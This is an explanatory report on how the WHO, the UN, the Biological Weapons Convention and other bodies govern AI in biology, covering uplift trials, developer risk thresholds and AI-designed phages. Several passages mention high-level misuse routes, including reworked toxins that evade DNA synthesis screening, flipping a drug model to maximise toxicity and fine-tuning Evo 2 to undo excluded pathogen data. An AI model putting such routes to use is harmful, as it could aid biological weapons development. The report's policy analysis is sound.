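# International bodies and rules for AI in the life sciences: the WHO, the United Nations and nonproliferation organisations

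## The risk, the bodies and their powers

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now help biologists plan experiments, design proteins and write the genomes of small viruses. The same help could serve someone who wants to build a biological weapon or who handles a dangerous microbe carelessly. Such work is dual-use research, meaning research with beneficial ends whose results or methods could also cause harm. Biorisk is the risk of harm from biological agents or research, whether through accident, unforeseen effects or deliberate misuse.

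No single international body is responsible for preventing the misuse of AI in biology. The closest thing to a universal rule is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The treaty dates from 1972 and has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The World Health Organization (WHO), parts of the United Nations, the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague, science academies and a few private institutes work on parts of the problem, but their powers are very unequal.

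### Two kinds of model

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task, including biology, and mostly produce text. Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. They produce predictions about biological material or designs for it, such as a string of amino acids or several thousand letters of DNA.

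General-purpose models and biological AI models would help a malicious user at different points. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), general-purpose models can find and combine scientific literature, help plan experiments, write code and troubleshoot. People with some university training in biology may gain more from this help than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. A biological AI model offers little to somebody who does not know what to ask it and has no laboratory to test the answer. It could offer a skilled team altered versions of known harmful proteins, different enough in sequence to evade DNA synthesis screening (the checks that suppliers of made-to-order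 DNA run on orders and customers). Chan and colleagues regard this reworking of known hazards as a near-term concern alongside wholly new designs.

Carelessness is a separate problem. A student may follow a confident but wrong protocol, and a researcher who optimises one property of a virus may not ask what else has changed. Even a benign tool can become dangerous with a small change. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took a drug-discovery model, switched its goal from minimising toxicity to maximising it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

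The line between the two kinds is blurring because developers now build agents, which are general-purpose models that break a goal into steps and call other software, including biological AI models. In one set of laboratory checks that Chan and colleagues describe, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a liquid-handling robot that assembled DNA with the expected sequence. The distinction still matters for governance because the controls differ. The company that runs a chatbot can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Many biological AI models are free to download, and once someone has downloaded one, its developer can do none of this. A survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Among the leading tools examined closely, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A model's size is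 also a poor guide to its risk. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that a fairly light model fine-tuned (trained further) on good genomic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria, so a rule that covers only the largest AI models would miss it.

### The evidence from people

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026. The trial gave 77 of its 153 participants, all with minimal laboratory experience, the leading LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction in a real laboratory on tasks that together model reverse genetics, the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. (The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.) The main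 endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without (6.6%).

The chatbots made no visible difference to who finished. But the trial had much less statistical power than its number of participants suggests, because almost nobody finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

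Other measurements in the trial suggest that LLMs helped. Participants with LLMs got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and those who succeeded at cell culture did so sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a post hoc statistical model and estimated that LLM access multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than a doubling. The companies' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological requests, were off, so weak safeguards cannot explain the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier. The models they tested date from mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

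The results are quite different for computer-based tasks. Also in February, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The LLMs working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting as much out of them as they could. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information. The groups were small, with ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one, and the participants knew whether they had an LLM.

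Both teams used models of roughly the same generation, so progress in AI cannot explain the gap between their results. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation, since answering a hard virology question is very different from keeping cells alive for three weeks. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Chan and colleagues caution against comparing such figures directly, because one study measured correct answers and the other measured completed procedures.

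Forecasts depend a good deal on what stopped the novices at the bench. A better chatbot may not help much if they lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for equipment and living cells that people usually learn from a teacher, but the barrier falls as models improve if the problem was bad advice. Hong and colleagues saw the LLMs frequently produce incorrect DNA sequences and recommend the wrong reagents. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later read the participants' transcripts, also found frequent wrong advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Better models may therefore remove part of the barrier, which is a reason not to take much comfort from the 5.2%.

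### What developers report

AI companies publish their own judgments in system cards, the documents that describe the tests of a new model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic reworded that threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of such a weapon. An earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification,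 though it reads like a higher threshold.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at the same level, and it later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, according to its Transparency Hub. Treating a model as CB-1 commits the company to the matching safeguards, but does not mean the company has seen a novice succeed.

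OpenAI sets a similar threshold. According to a June 2025 BGR report, a model reaches the company's "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully assist novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. By November 2026, OpenAI was also testing abilities closer to those of a working scientist. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which the model must predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out on its own.

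These companies are assessing their own work, mostly with tests that outsiders cannot repeat. MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on the later Claude Mythos 5.1 noted how much that decision depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

There is also some evidence of actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company blocked them, though no law required it to, as Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report*. One case involved changing an avian influenza virus to study how it adapts to mammals, which legitimate laboratories also do to anticipate pandemics (Playtech.ro, *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice*). The same article cites the view of Filippa Lentzos, a security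 researcher at King's College London, that AI amplifies expertise but does not replace it. The five cases fit this view because the users were trained scientists.

### Viruses designed by AI

The main example for biological AI models is *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, a paper by King, Driscoll and colleagues published in *Science* in August 2026. It reported the first complete genomes of bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria, to be produced by a generative model. The researchers used a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174 as their template. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked, and these could kill even *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, according to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. The purpose was medical, since doctors could use phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

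Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* disagree about what the work means for safety. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, thinks the paper raises serious regulatory and safety concerns, because it confirms that the technology to generate fitter viruses exists and because other scientists may be less careful. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University considers the risk lower than that from ordinary LLMs, because somebody has to build and test every design, and most fail. Simon Jackson, who leads phage research at Waikato University, adds that half of the working phages had acquired mutations along the way, so natural evolution probably contributed to the result.

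None of these viruses infects humans. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The developers of the phage models left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but it is unsettled how much protection this gives. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, whose commentary Kovac quotes, call the safeguard commendable but say that further training on pathogen data can partly undo it. Chan and colleagues describe one such attempt, in which a team fine-tuned Evo 2, one of the two models in the phage work, on 110 harmful human viruses. The team recovered a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity, which is a good deal easier than designing them.

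The dispute in late 2026 is mostly about pace and who benefits first. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that laboratories, staff and equipment are still real barriers but are weakening. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a weapons project by itself. The two claims are compatible, and there is a case for international rules even if AI tools only shorten the work of people who already have a laboratory.

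### Norms, guidance, duties and reports

International bodies can respond with instruments of very different force, and people often run them together.

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct. The clearest one here is that no government claims a right to biological weapons. "There are no States that say they need biological weapons," Daniel Feakes, then head of the BWC's small secretariat, told UN News in 2018. Such a norm has some value even when a state breaks it in secret, because the state has to lie about it.

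Guidance, codes and voluntary standards make up soft law, which shapes conduct without imposing a legal duty. The Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, are an example. Governments can disagree over even a non-binding text like this. In August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), China wanted the BWC's members to "acknowledge" the guidelines, Iran preferred "take note", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence.

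A binding duty is a legal obligation. States that join the BWC must destroy their stockpiles and production facilities. The UN Security Council can also impose binding duties, and its Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep biological weapons from non-state groups.

The BWC's confidence-building measures are a reporting arrangement under which states agree to submit annual reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. Nobody checks the reports, and a state that submits none faces no penalty. Such reporting can reassure states that already tend to trust one another, but it will not expose a state that is cheating.

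### What the BWC requires, and why nobody inspects

The BWC had 189 States Parties, the states bound by it, in November 2026, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Egypt, Syria and Israel are among those outside. Seven of its articles matter for the cases that follow:

- Article I: never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment for their hostile use.
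- Article III: do not transfer these things to anyone, or help anyone to make or acquire them.
- Article IV: take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent such activities at home.
- Article V: consult and cooperate with other States Parties when problems arise.
- Article VI: a State Party that suspects a breach may complain to the Security Council, and all must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.
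- Article X: share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible, and do not hamper peaceful development.
- Article XII: hold a conference to review the treaty, taking new science and technology into account.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it bans a weapon designed by AI just as it bans one made from a natural pathogen. An AI model is neither an agent nor a means of delivery, so the treaty applies to it mainly through Articles III and IV, which forbid states to help anyone acquire biological weapons and require them to prevent the development of such weapons on their territory. Article X, however, promotes the exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. States that export biological equipment have long wanted to keep control over what they sell, while importing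 states have objected to refusals. A country whose scientists cannot get a restricted biological AI model could make the same complaint.

Nothing in this list provides for routine checks. The 1972 negotiators left out verification (procedures for checking whether states keep to a treaty), partly because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its soil and partly because Western governments thought the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme in breach of the treaty, as Russia's president admitted in 1992.

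In 1994 the States Parties created a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities and accepted visits to them. A new organisation would have run the system and investigated suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its delegation argued that the measures would not expose a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the US objection was enough to block the draft. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference broke off for a year without agreement.

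The American objection had some substance. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and an attack may at first look like a natural epidemic, as Fakti.bg notes, so an inspector has much less evidence to work with than at a chemical weapons plant. But the failure left the BWC with very few resources. In 2018 its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, had only a handful of people, UN News reported, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had a staff of 500 and trained its own inspectors. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) still described the unit's resources as meagre. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the States Parties set up a Working Group whose talks were due to resume on 7 December 2026.

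### The bodies

The UN's scientific panel on AI is a group of experts that assesses evidence for governments. The InterAcademy Partnership links national academies of science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private institute in Washington, also works on biological threats. It helped create the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva foundation that works on DNA synthesis screening. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards. The bodies without the power to compel anyone are the easiest for AI developers to access.

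| Body | Membership | Legal power | Decision rule | Do AI developers have a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC States Parties | 189 states (November 2026) | The treaty binds them; no power to inspect | Consensus | No; outside experts can attend open meetings |
| WHO | Nearly all states | Issues guidance; its assembly can also adopt treaties and binding health regulations | Majority vote, two-thirds for treaties; usually consensus in practice | No; its staff can consult them |
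| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Can bind all UN members | Nine votes and no veto by a permanent member | No; the Council can invite them to speak |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | None; assesses evidence | Agrees reports, not rules | No; members serve as individuals |
| OPCW | States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspects sites and monitors the destruction of chemical weapons | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds on matters of substance | No |
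| InterAcademy Partnership | Academies of science, medicine and engineering | None; issues guidance | Its own governing bodies | No |
| NTI | Private institute | None | Its own board | No vote; they can join its forum on AI and biology |
| IBBIS | Private foundation | None; develops tools and standards | Its own board | No reserved seat; companies can join technical work |
| ISO | National standards bodies | None, unless a law or contract adopts a standard | Two-thirds of participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Only through national delegations |

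## The WHO's guidance on dual-use research and its application to AI

The World Health Organization (WHO) has issued only non-binding guidance on dual-use research, although its assembly can adopt treaties. The main text is the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which is about 180 pages long. The WHO wrote it mainly for governments and regulators, but also for the scientists, institutions, funders, journals and companies that carry out or support research. The WHO's 2010 guidance dealt with infectious agents and toxins, while the 2022 framework covers all the life sciences and the fields merging with them, including AI.

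The WHO consulted academies, publishers and research funders in 2020, set up working groups of outside experts in 2021 and invited public comment for three weeks in February 2022. It published the framework that September, about two months before ChatGPT came out, so the framework is unlikely to contain much about chatbots. The WHO describes it as a starting point for countries to adapt and deliberately set no specific standards. Governments and laboratories therefore cannot breach the framework, and they have no duty to report whether they use it.

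### Values, tools and tasks

The WHO uses the term "biorisk management" to cover biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Biosafety prevents accidental exposure to biological agents and their accidental release. Laboratory biosecurity protects agents, data, equipment and skills against theft and misuse. Oversight of dual-use research is the least developed of the three. In 2022 many countries had laws on biosafety and several had laws on biosecurity, but few had any that dealt explicitly with dual-use research.

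Countries that do regulate risky research often rely on lists, and the WHO warns that these quickly become outdated as technology advances. A 2004 American report, for example, named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed in advance, such as making a vaccine ineffective or widening the range of hosts a pathogen can infect. All seven involve microbes, so the list would not cover training a model on protein sequences. The WHO sees more promise in systems based on risk assessment. In the United Kingdom, any organisation that genetically modifies organisms must have an internal committee that reviews the risks of the work and can refuse permission.

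Nine values are supposed to guide whatever system a country chooses, each with commitments attached:

- Health, safety and security: use the life sciences for peaceful purposes, with suitable precautions.
- Responsible stewardship of science: look for foreseeable harm, and ask whether less risky research would bring the same benefit.
- Integrity: publish information good enough for others to reproduce and review, and report unsafe or illegal work.
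- Fairness: share benefits, skills and research capacity, and protect both whistle-blowers and the people they accuse.
- Openness, transparency, honesty and accountability: make scientific information accessible, except in the rare cases where wide release would threaten safety or security.
- Inclusiveness and collaboration: involve other disciplines, cultures and countries.
- Social justice: give scientists in poorer countries fair access to training and a part in governance.
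- Intergenerational justice: manage harms that might fall on future generations.
- Public education, engagement and empowerment: explain benefits and dangers to the public, and let people take part in discussions about future uses.

Openness and security conflict whenever a research result could do harm. The WHO acknowledges this and says there is no single way to resolve it. It asks only that decision-makers use an open and accountable process. That is reasonable for guidance that almost every country has to be able to use, but it gives little help in deciding hard cases.

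The WHO treats scientists as the first line of control and their employers as the second, with governments ultimately responsible for the standards everyone else must meet. The table lists each group's main tasks and the point at which it would come across a biological AI model.

| Actor | What the WHO asks of it | Where a biological AI model would come up |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Assess risks before starting, look for safer methods, reassess when results surprise them | Choice of training data and of what the model should optimise |
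| Research institutions | Check the scientists' assessments, control sensitive information, run audits, train staff | The decision to release a model |
| Funders | Ask applicants about misuse, attach conditions to grants, reconsider funding after a serious failure | The application for money |
| Publishers and editors | Screen manuscripts, train reviewers, delay or change a paper where the risk is too high | Code and data that accompany a paper |
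| Companies | Assess work and orders for misuse, verify customers, control sensitive information | Licences and customer checks |
| National governments | Make and enforce rules, keep track of dual-use research, cover private as well as public work | Whether the law reaches model developers at all |

The WHO notes that governments that oversee dual-use research often cover only publicly funded work. Canada is an exception, since it requires every organisation to assess dual-use risks, whatever the source of its funds. Covering private work matters a good deal for AI because, without such a rule, a university group with a small public grant might face more questions about a protein model than a well-funded company with a far stronger one.

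### What the framework contains on AI

AI appears in the framework mostly as one of several fields converging with biology, alongside chemistry and nanotechnology. The WHO is concerned that risks may arise where two fields meet and neither field's rules apply. As examples, the framework briefly mentions that someone could misuse drug-discovery AI to find toxic molecules, as in the experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, and that AI could make it easier to attack biotechnology companies' computers or to spread disinformation.

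The WHO notes that large collections of health and DNA data also have dual-use potential. Researchers need access to them, especially in an emergency, but the data must also be kept secure. The WHO was not writing specifically about training data, but the same point applies to it because a biological AI model can only learn what its data contain.

An annex works through seven scenarios, on gene therapy, neurobiology, DNA synthesis, mutational scanning, a mobile public health laboratory, gene drives and international research on dangerous pathogens. None is about an AI model. The mutational scanning scenario comes closest, because researchers use the technique to measure the effects of very many mutations, and these measurements make good training data.

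The WHO wrote seven checklists, but none is for AI developers. One is for the private sector, by which the WHO means companies that develop commercial products from biology or provide research services such as DNA synthesis. A drug company with its own protein model fits that description, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot does not fit it well. The WHO invites anyone without a checklist to put one together from the existing questions.

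### A protein-design model in six steps

Suppose a university institute has trained a model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, and wants to post the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) for anyone to download. The institute can use the WHO's six-step method and its checklist for research institutions to decide whether to do so, though it will have to adapt some questions that make sense only in a laboratory.

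The institute first collects information on risks and benefits. The scientists who built the model assess these, and the institute considers whether it agrees. The benefits might be new antivirals or cheaper industrial enzymes. One risk is that a user asks for a known toxin in a form that would evade DNA synthesis screening. The checklist also covers whether the staff are qualified for the work. Many institutes would struggle with this, because a machine-learning group may have no toxin specialist and a biosafety committee may have nobody who can judge a model. Another item is whether a different method or organism would be safer, and the equivalent for a model is different training data. The institute could leave out toxins, but this would reduce performance somewhat, and somebody else might add them back by fine-tuning. The institute also needs to find out whether export controls apply.

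The institute then considers the values in the WHO's guidance. A free download would promote openness and social justice, because a scientist in a poor country would get the same tool as one in a rich country. Security is a reason to restrict the release. The WHO does not rank these values, so the institute has to choose which to put first. The obvious way to make that choice accountable is to record the reasons in writing.

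In step three, the institute identifies everyone who has a role in managing the risk and plans how to communicate with them. This includes the funder, the journal, the national regulator and the website that would host the files. It also includes the DNA suppliers, who are easier to forget but would receive the orders if somebody tried to make a dangerous design. The institute could send the suppliers test sequences before the release so that they could check whether their screening still works.

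The institute chooses its measures only after that, and they should be in proportion to the risk. It could publish everything, keep the weights and let people use the model on its own servers, or give the model only to users it has checked (managed access). The checklist also includes audits, controls on sensitive information and a confidential channel for staff who think the release is a mistake. The WHO reminds institutions that they can reduce the risk to zero only by not doing the work.

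Step five is to put the measures into practice, with a realistic timetable, enough resources and the support of key stakeholders. This is a serious obstacle because somebody has to run the servers and check applicants for as long as the model is in use, and a research grant may end after a few years.

The last step is to review the whole arrangement and adapt it when new findings come in. Although a laboratory can stop an experiment that is going wrong, the institute cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A careful institute would therefore do part of the review before the full release, by giving the model to a small group first and testing what they can do with it.

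An institute that followed this guidance would have considered its decision properly, but the checklist sets no level of risk at which a model must not be released. Two institutes with identical models could both complete it conscientiously, and one could publish the weights while the other withheld them.

### Advisers, a pilot and the publishers

After publishing the framework, the WHO set up an outside advisory group on the subject. According to the WHO's web page on the group's mandate, *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, its members give independent advice on biorisks, dual-use research and advances in biology "and related technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. The group first met in Geneva in April 2024. The WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* lists reports from that meeting and from three later ones, in June and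 October 2024 and January 2025.

Filippa Lentzos had been rapporteur of the working group on the framework's values. Shortly after the advisory group's first meeting, Madad and Lentzos (2024), in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management*, called transparency the key to the whole framework, and said they were speaking for themselves.

Members of the advisory group also contributed to the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (5 February 2026), a supplement to the framework. It adds advice for groups that the framework covers only briefly, such as heads of laboratories, biodefence scientists and young people. It does not mention AI, which is strange because it opens with the speed of scientific change and the WHO issued it in the same month as the two trials of novices with chatbots. It advises companies to have sound biosafety and biosecurity, fund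 ethical research and work with regulators, but offers AI developers nothing about models or training data.

The supplement acknowledges that there is no international standard for weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits. The whole six-step method depends on that weighing.

Uganda piloted the framework. In *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, the WHO's regional office for Africa presents the convergence of biology, biotechnology and AI as the background to the exercise. The pilot ended in a report, *Mitigating biorisks and governing dual-use research in Uganda*, which the WHO offers as a resource. This is the clearest sign that a government has tried the guidance. A national pilot can test whether ministries and laboratories can adapt the framework to their own laws and budgets, but it is a much weaker test of how the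 framework would work for a company in California or Shenzhen that is about to release an AI model.

The WHO probably addressed the AI problem most directly at a meeting on 30 September 2025 with large journal publishers, editors and a publisher of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. Some journals ask authors to declare dual-use concerns, send difficult papers to expert reviewers and pass the worst cases to senior staff. Participants named AI as one of their difficulties, along with conflicting definitions of dual-use research and authors who do not realise that their work could cause harm. They wanted more consistent assessment methods, more expertise in new fields and better management of sensitive data and code.

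They also worried about other routes to publication. A journal can hold back a paper, but the authors may already have posted it as a preprint and put the code on a public website. The study of AI-designed phages went online as a preprint in September 2025, eleven months before *Science* published it, so the journal's editors could not have kept it from the public. Reproducibility makes the conflict worse, because the code and data that let other scientists check a model are also what a malicious user would want. For AI models, the institution and the funder are better placed to act than the journal, because they are involved before anything is public.

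### The assessment tool and its score

In its February supplement, the WHO listed its Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool as forthcoming. In August, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, presented the tool along with others at a side event that it ran with the Implementation Support Unit during the BWC Working Group's ninth session (UNIDIR, 2026).

The tool turns the framework into a guided self-assessment, with one version for countries and another for institutions. Users work through steps on an online platform, which then generates a risk score and identifies priority actions. UNIDIR says the tool is meant to help states find the gaps in their own governance. A bad score should therefore indicate weak rules and checks, not necessarily dangerous work in a laboratory.

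UNIDIR does not explain how the platform calculates the score. This matters because the weights in such a formula determine what a government fixes first. A country with good biosafety but no oversight of AI models could score well or badly, depending on how much weight, if any, the formula gives to that oversight.

The 2022 framework suggests how the WHO approaches scoring. It contains a grid that rates policy tools from one to four plus signs against goals such as fewer accidents or a faster response to incidents. In the example, government oversight and reporting rules score three for reducing accidents, codes of conduct from scientific societies score two, and funding for safety and security research scores one. For a rapid response to incidents, research funding scores highest with three, and the codes score one. The WHO calls these scores illustrative. They compare tools rather than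 countries, so the new platform may well work differently, but the grid shows why a country that relies on a single kind of measure will have gaps.

Self-assessment can be unreliable because the people who answer the questions are also affected by the score. It is more trustworthy when an institution uses it privately to compare its current position with that of a year earlier. If the WHO gathered the results and published totals, it would also learn how many governments and institutions use its guidance.

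### Laboratory security and medical AI

The WHO updated its guidance on laboratory biosecurity in 2024. According to Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*, the WHO now names AI among the emerging threats to laboratory security, along with genetic engineering, disinformation and biology experiments by amateurs. Its recommended measures include staff screening and training, audits, cybersecurity, and national bodies that approve and oversee hazardous research.

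The WHO includes information and technology in what biosecurity should protect, so a laboratory could use most of these measures to stop someone stealing an AI model or a sensitive data set. The measures do nothing when a model's owner gives it away, which is more common with biological AI models. Ordinary hacking was also a more immediate problem in 2024 than more unusual threats. In June, an attack deleted parts of the computer systems of South Africa's national laboratory service, including some on its backup server, and left the public health system without test results.

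That year the World Health Assembly also passed a resolution on laboratory risks. It called on member states to include biological risk management in their national biosafety and biosecurity policies, and asked the WHO for guidance on agents that could cause catastrophic harm. A resolution has more political weight than a guidance document because governments adopt it, but neither is binding.

The WHO developed its ethics guidance on AI separately from its dual-use framework, although the framework draws on the first volume, published in 2021 on AI for health, for advice on balancing conflicting principles. In January 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of material, such as text and images. It covers their use in health care, medical education, administration and research. Its main concerns are false or biased answers, doctors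 relying too much on the models, and patient privacy. These are ways a model can serve its user badly, so they don't include the risk that a model gives effective help to someone planning biological misuse. A developer could follow this guidance closely and still never test whether its model helps people make a pathogen.

### Evidence of uptake

Critics of guidance like this object that it is voluntary and that hardly anyone measures its effect. The WHO deliberately made it voluntary because countries differ enormously in money, laws and the kinds of research they do, and a text requiring the same system everywhere would probably have satisfied nobody. Flexible guidance can also cover a technology that did not exist when the WHO wrote it, as the example of the protein model shows. The drawback is that the framework sets no minimum requirements, so a government can do nothing without breaching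 it.

Most of the available data concern the WHO's own activities. The organisation has an online course on dual-use research that takes about three hours and requires no previous knowledge, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. It also held an online briefing on the framework on 3 December 2024. Medical Dialogues' *Harnessing Innovation, ensuring responsible use of life sciences* (2025) mentions 66 laboratory scientists among the attendees, while the WHO puts the number of life scientists worldwide in the millions.

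The Uganda pilot and the publishers' meeting are better evidence because they involved people with the power to change something, but neither shows that a government passed a law or that a developer altered a release because of the framework. The WHO acknowledged in 2022 that earlier training and awareness projects had not always shown whether they were effective.

Progress on biosafety and biosecurity can in principle be measured. Countries can already volunteer for a joint external evaluation, in which they and outside experts assess how well the country can prevent, detect and respond to health threats. The WHO's checklists draw on the evaluation's biosafety and biosecurity indicators. Health Policy Watch reports that, after a review in 2022, the WHO named awareness of biosafety and biosecurity as one of its members' weakest capacities. Later rounds could show whether awareness has improved,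 but not whether the framework caused the improvement. The WHO also promised to evaluate the evidence three to five years after the framework's publication, between September 2025 and September 2027. Without that evaluation, the critics have the stronger case.

Funders could do the most to give the guidance some force without a new law. The European Union already asks special questions of applicants whose projects could be misused, and large British research funders require grant holders to comply with risk-related regulations. If funders wrote the WHO's checklist into their contracts, scientists who ignored it would risk losing funding. This would still not affect companies that pay for their own research.

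### Pathogen data, where WHO law could matter

The WHO's members have been negotiating binding rules on sharing the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, an important kind of data for biological AI models. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Article 12 provides for a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system, under which states would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

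The assembly left the terms of this exchange to an annex, which governments planned to finish before its May 2026 session. The agreement can open for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The 2025 text therefore does not oblige any government to share a sequence. The United States withdrew from the talks and, in January 2026, left the WHO, so the agreement is unlikely to bind the country where many of the leading AI developers work.

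In 2025 and 2026, by contrast, several biosecurity researchers proposed tiers of access to biological data, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Most data would stay open, but users of the riskiest data would have to show who they are and why they need them, and might have to work in a secure computing environment. The greatest worry is data that connect genetic changes with what a virus does, such as which mutations help it spread between people or escape immunity. A model learns much less about this from a genome alone than from a large table of experimental results.

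Safeguards on AI models are easier to undo when the data they leave out are freely available, which is a reason to control access to data as well. The developers of the phage model Evo 2 excluded human viruses from its training data as a precaution, but a team partly reversed this by fine-tuning the model on publicly available sequences. Tiered access would help mostly with future data, since nobody can withdraw what people have already copied.

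A duty to share and a system of tiers can coexist, depending on who the annex allows to use the sequences and on what terms. A government can send a sequence promptly to a WHO system without putting it on a website for anonymous download. In the annex talks, African and other developing countries pressed for users to register, so that companies could not take sequences and avoid sharing the benefits. A tiered system would also need registration, for security. Registration for benefit-sharing identifies who owes something, so a company with bad intentions but a valid account would pass. Security requires somebody to judge whether the user is safe.

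That judgement prompts the equity objection. The countries where new diseases emerge often have few advanced laboratories, and their scientists could have to apply to a committee in Europe or North America for data that came from their own patients. Many of these countries have reason to be suspicious. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries imposed travel bans within days. A restricted tier could also widen the gap in AI, because large companies and rich universities would meet the security requirements more easily. The WHO's commitments to fairness and social justice support this objection, which resembles the complaint about export controls that importing states have long made under Article X of the BWC.

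Supporters of tiered access reply that the restricted tier would be small and would exclude the ordinary sequences that health services use to track outbreaks. They can add that a pandemic does the most harm where health systems are weakest, so poorer countries have much to gain from preventing one. This is a good answer as long as the restricted tier stays small. It would be more convincing if scientists from the countries that supply the data sat on the bodies that decide on access, and if applicants were guaranteed a quick decision and a right of appeal.

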